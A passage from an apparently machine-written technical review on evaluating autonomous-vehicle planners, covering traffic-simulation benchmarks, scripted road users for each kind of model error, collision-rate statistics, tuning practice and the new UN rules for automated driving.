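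Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge scores simulated traffic by how closely it matches recorded traffic. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the score combines measures of speed and acceleration, interaction between road users, and position on the map, and the 2025 version added traffic-light violations. The best simulators are hard to use for creating test drivers because most of the top-ranked ones in 2025 don't let the tester control how the simulated drivers behave, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

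The challenge is also a weak guide to rare behavior. On BehaviorBench's scenes, real recordings scored 0.80 on the 2024 version of this measure and IDM traffic scored 0.67, although IDM cars can't change lanes. A simulator that never produced a driver who ignores a stop sign would lose almost no points. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, add that such benchmarks often let the simulator also control the ego vehicle, so they don't measure how simulated drivers respond when an independent planner does something unexpected. Their benchmark separates control of the ego vehicle from control of the other drivers.

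BehaviorBench comes closest to testing planners against different kinds of people. It takes 1,000 interactive and 1,000 random scenes from Waymo's recordings and runs each with eight kinds of traffic, including IDM, SMART, replayed recordings, and aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. One planner it tests learned by *self-play*, driving among copies of itself. It almost never caused a collision among those copies, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars, and further training did not close the gap.

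The paper concludes that the planner had overfitted to its training partners. The collision rates support this better than the overall scores do. On the interactive scenes, the self-play planner scored 22 percent lower in IDM traffic than among copies of itself, but the three other standard planners, which never trained with those copies, also scored 17 to 27 percent lower.

A few test sets include road users who behave dangerously. interPlan has 80 hand-made scenes, some with jaywalkers. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) runs the same nuPlan scenes with ordinary traffic and with up to two adversarial road users at a time. *CriticalScenes* (2026) builds collision courses from ordinary recordings. But whether a model is misspecified for a given road user depends on the model as well as the road user. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a constant-velocity forecast predicted positions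 a tenth of a second ahead more accurately than their neural network did, and that the network's disadvantage was greater in IDM traffic than in SMART traffic. A planner with a learned predictor may therefore lose confidence in its predictions of the IDM cars, the most orderly in nuPlan, because they don't drive like people.

There are few results for confidence-aware methods on these benchmarks. Distelzweig and colleagues measured their 11 percent gain on the interPlan lane changes in SMART traffic. On randomly chosen nuPlan scenes in the same traffic, their planner scored 86.5, while the planner that supplies its candidate paths scored 89.5. In IDM traffic, a version with an added constant-velocity check was ahead by only 84.5 to 84.1 on the lane changes. None of these figures isolates the effect of the confidence estimate, which consistently affected only the time-to-collision score. The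 nuPlan and BehaviorBench scores don't include detection delay or the time taken to regain confidence.

### A test set for model errors

A tester who wants those figures has to script the drivers, because measuring a delay requires knowing when the departure began. The table lists one scripted road user for each kind of model error.

| What the model gets wrong | Scripted road user | Good result |
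|---|---|---|
| A goal is missing | Driver slows as if to turn right, then stops in the lane to park | The ego vehicle can still stop, although confidence was high |
| The reward leaves out a feature | Cyclist swings out around an opening car door | The plan leaves room for the swerve |
| β is wrong | Driver intends to yield but is much more erratic than the drivers used to fit β | β settles near her true value |
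| Reactions | Driver never looks at the ego vehicle | The ego vehicle gives up the merge in time |
| Systematic bias | Driver overtakes and cuts back to reach her exit | The forecast covers the cut before it begins |
| Dynamics | Person pushes a bicycle across the road and the software labels her a cyclist | The predicted region includes her path |

Each road user should depart from the model at different times in different versions of a test. She can depart from the start, or after several seconds of modeled behavior that have raised the planner's confidence. She can also depart briefly and then return to the predicted behavior, which lets testers measure how long the planner takes to regain confidence. The test set also needs people who fit the model throughout, because false alarms and lost progress show up only with them.

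Apart from the scripted error, the simulated driver should be competent. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, argue that simulated road users must behave as intended because accidental collisions distort the results. For example, a driver who runs the stop sign as scripted but then accidentally hits a parked car is useless for measuring detection.

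Six kinds of error and three timings make 18 cases. At 299 runs each, they require 5,382 runs, which is practical only in simulation. Even a good system, with a true collision rate of 0.1 percent per run, has a 74 percent chance of completing one case without a collision and a 0.5 percent chance of completing all 18 without one. The tester should therefore decide in advance how many collisions to allow in each case.

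The rates for separate cases can then be combined into a rate for real traffic:

$$P(\text{collision})=\sum_k f_k\,p_k,$$

where f_k is how often case k occurs on the road and p_k is the collision rate in that case. Suppose drivers depart from the model in 1 percent of encounters and the system collides with 10 percent of them, but with only 0.01 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.11 percent, and about nine in ten collisions involve the rare drivers. A random sample of 299 encounters would contain about three such drivers. The frequencies f_k have to come from recorded traffic, and for rare behavior they are very uncertain.

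### Baselines and tuning

A fair comparison keeps the planner and the scenes the same and changes only the treatment of uncertainty. Comparing the adaptive system with fixed low and high values of β tests whether adapting β helps at all, and comparing it with a moderate constant is a stricter test. Comparing it with using the full worst-case set shows how much progress the confidence estimate recovers and how many more collisions it allows.

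The comparison should include a constant-velocity predictor, because PDM-Closed relies on one, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge and scores 92 on nuPlan's standard scenes. It should also include a current learned predictor without a confidence estimate, because a better forecast might make the estimate redundant. The choice of benchmark scenes can also favor one system. The difficult nuPlan scenes in the table above are the 20 of each type, out of 100 tried, on which PDM-Closed did worst, so any other planner has an advantage over it there.

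Any system can reduce collisions by driving more slowly, so the tester should run each one at several levels of caution and plot collisions against travel time. A confidence-aware system is better than another system if it has fewer collisions at the same travel time.

The engineer has to fix the lowest β, the forgetting rate, the alarm thresholds and the size of the predicted region before seeing the test cases, because reporting only the settings that did best can make the system look safer than it is. Suppose ten settings all have a true collision rate of 5 percent, and the engineer tries each on 20 fresh runs. Each setting has a 36 percent chance of having no collisions, but the chance that at least one of the ten has none is 99 percent.

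Tuning and test clips should come from different locations, because two clips from the same junction share its layout and often its drivers. Baselines need the same tuning effort as the system. Once a test failure leads to a change in the system, those test cases belong to the tuning set.

### What regulators ask for

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. An official quoted in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft regulation requires a vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

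The manufacturer has to make a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) would require validation by simulation, track tests and real-world tests, followed by monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft relies on this process instead of explicit performance metrics. The tester therefore has to choose and justify the acceptable collision rate and the number of runs.

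IEEE 2846 is more specific about other road users, because it calls for bounds on what they might reasonably do, set by the developer. In a confidence-aware system, these bounds change during the drive. A convincing safety case would have to justify the narrowest bounds the vehicle ever uses, and show how often drivers exceed them and whether the vehicle then reacts in time. The most direct evidence is coverage and detection delay for unmodeled drivers.

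The UN rules also require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria. The reversals between PDM-Closed and Diffusion-Planner show why a manufacturer should repeat its tests in more than one kind of simulated traffic.
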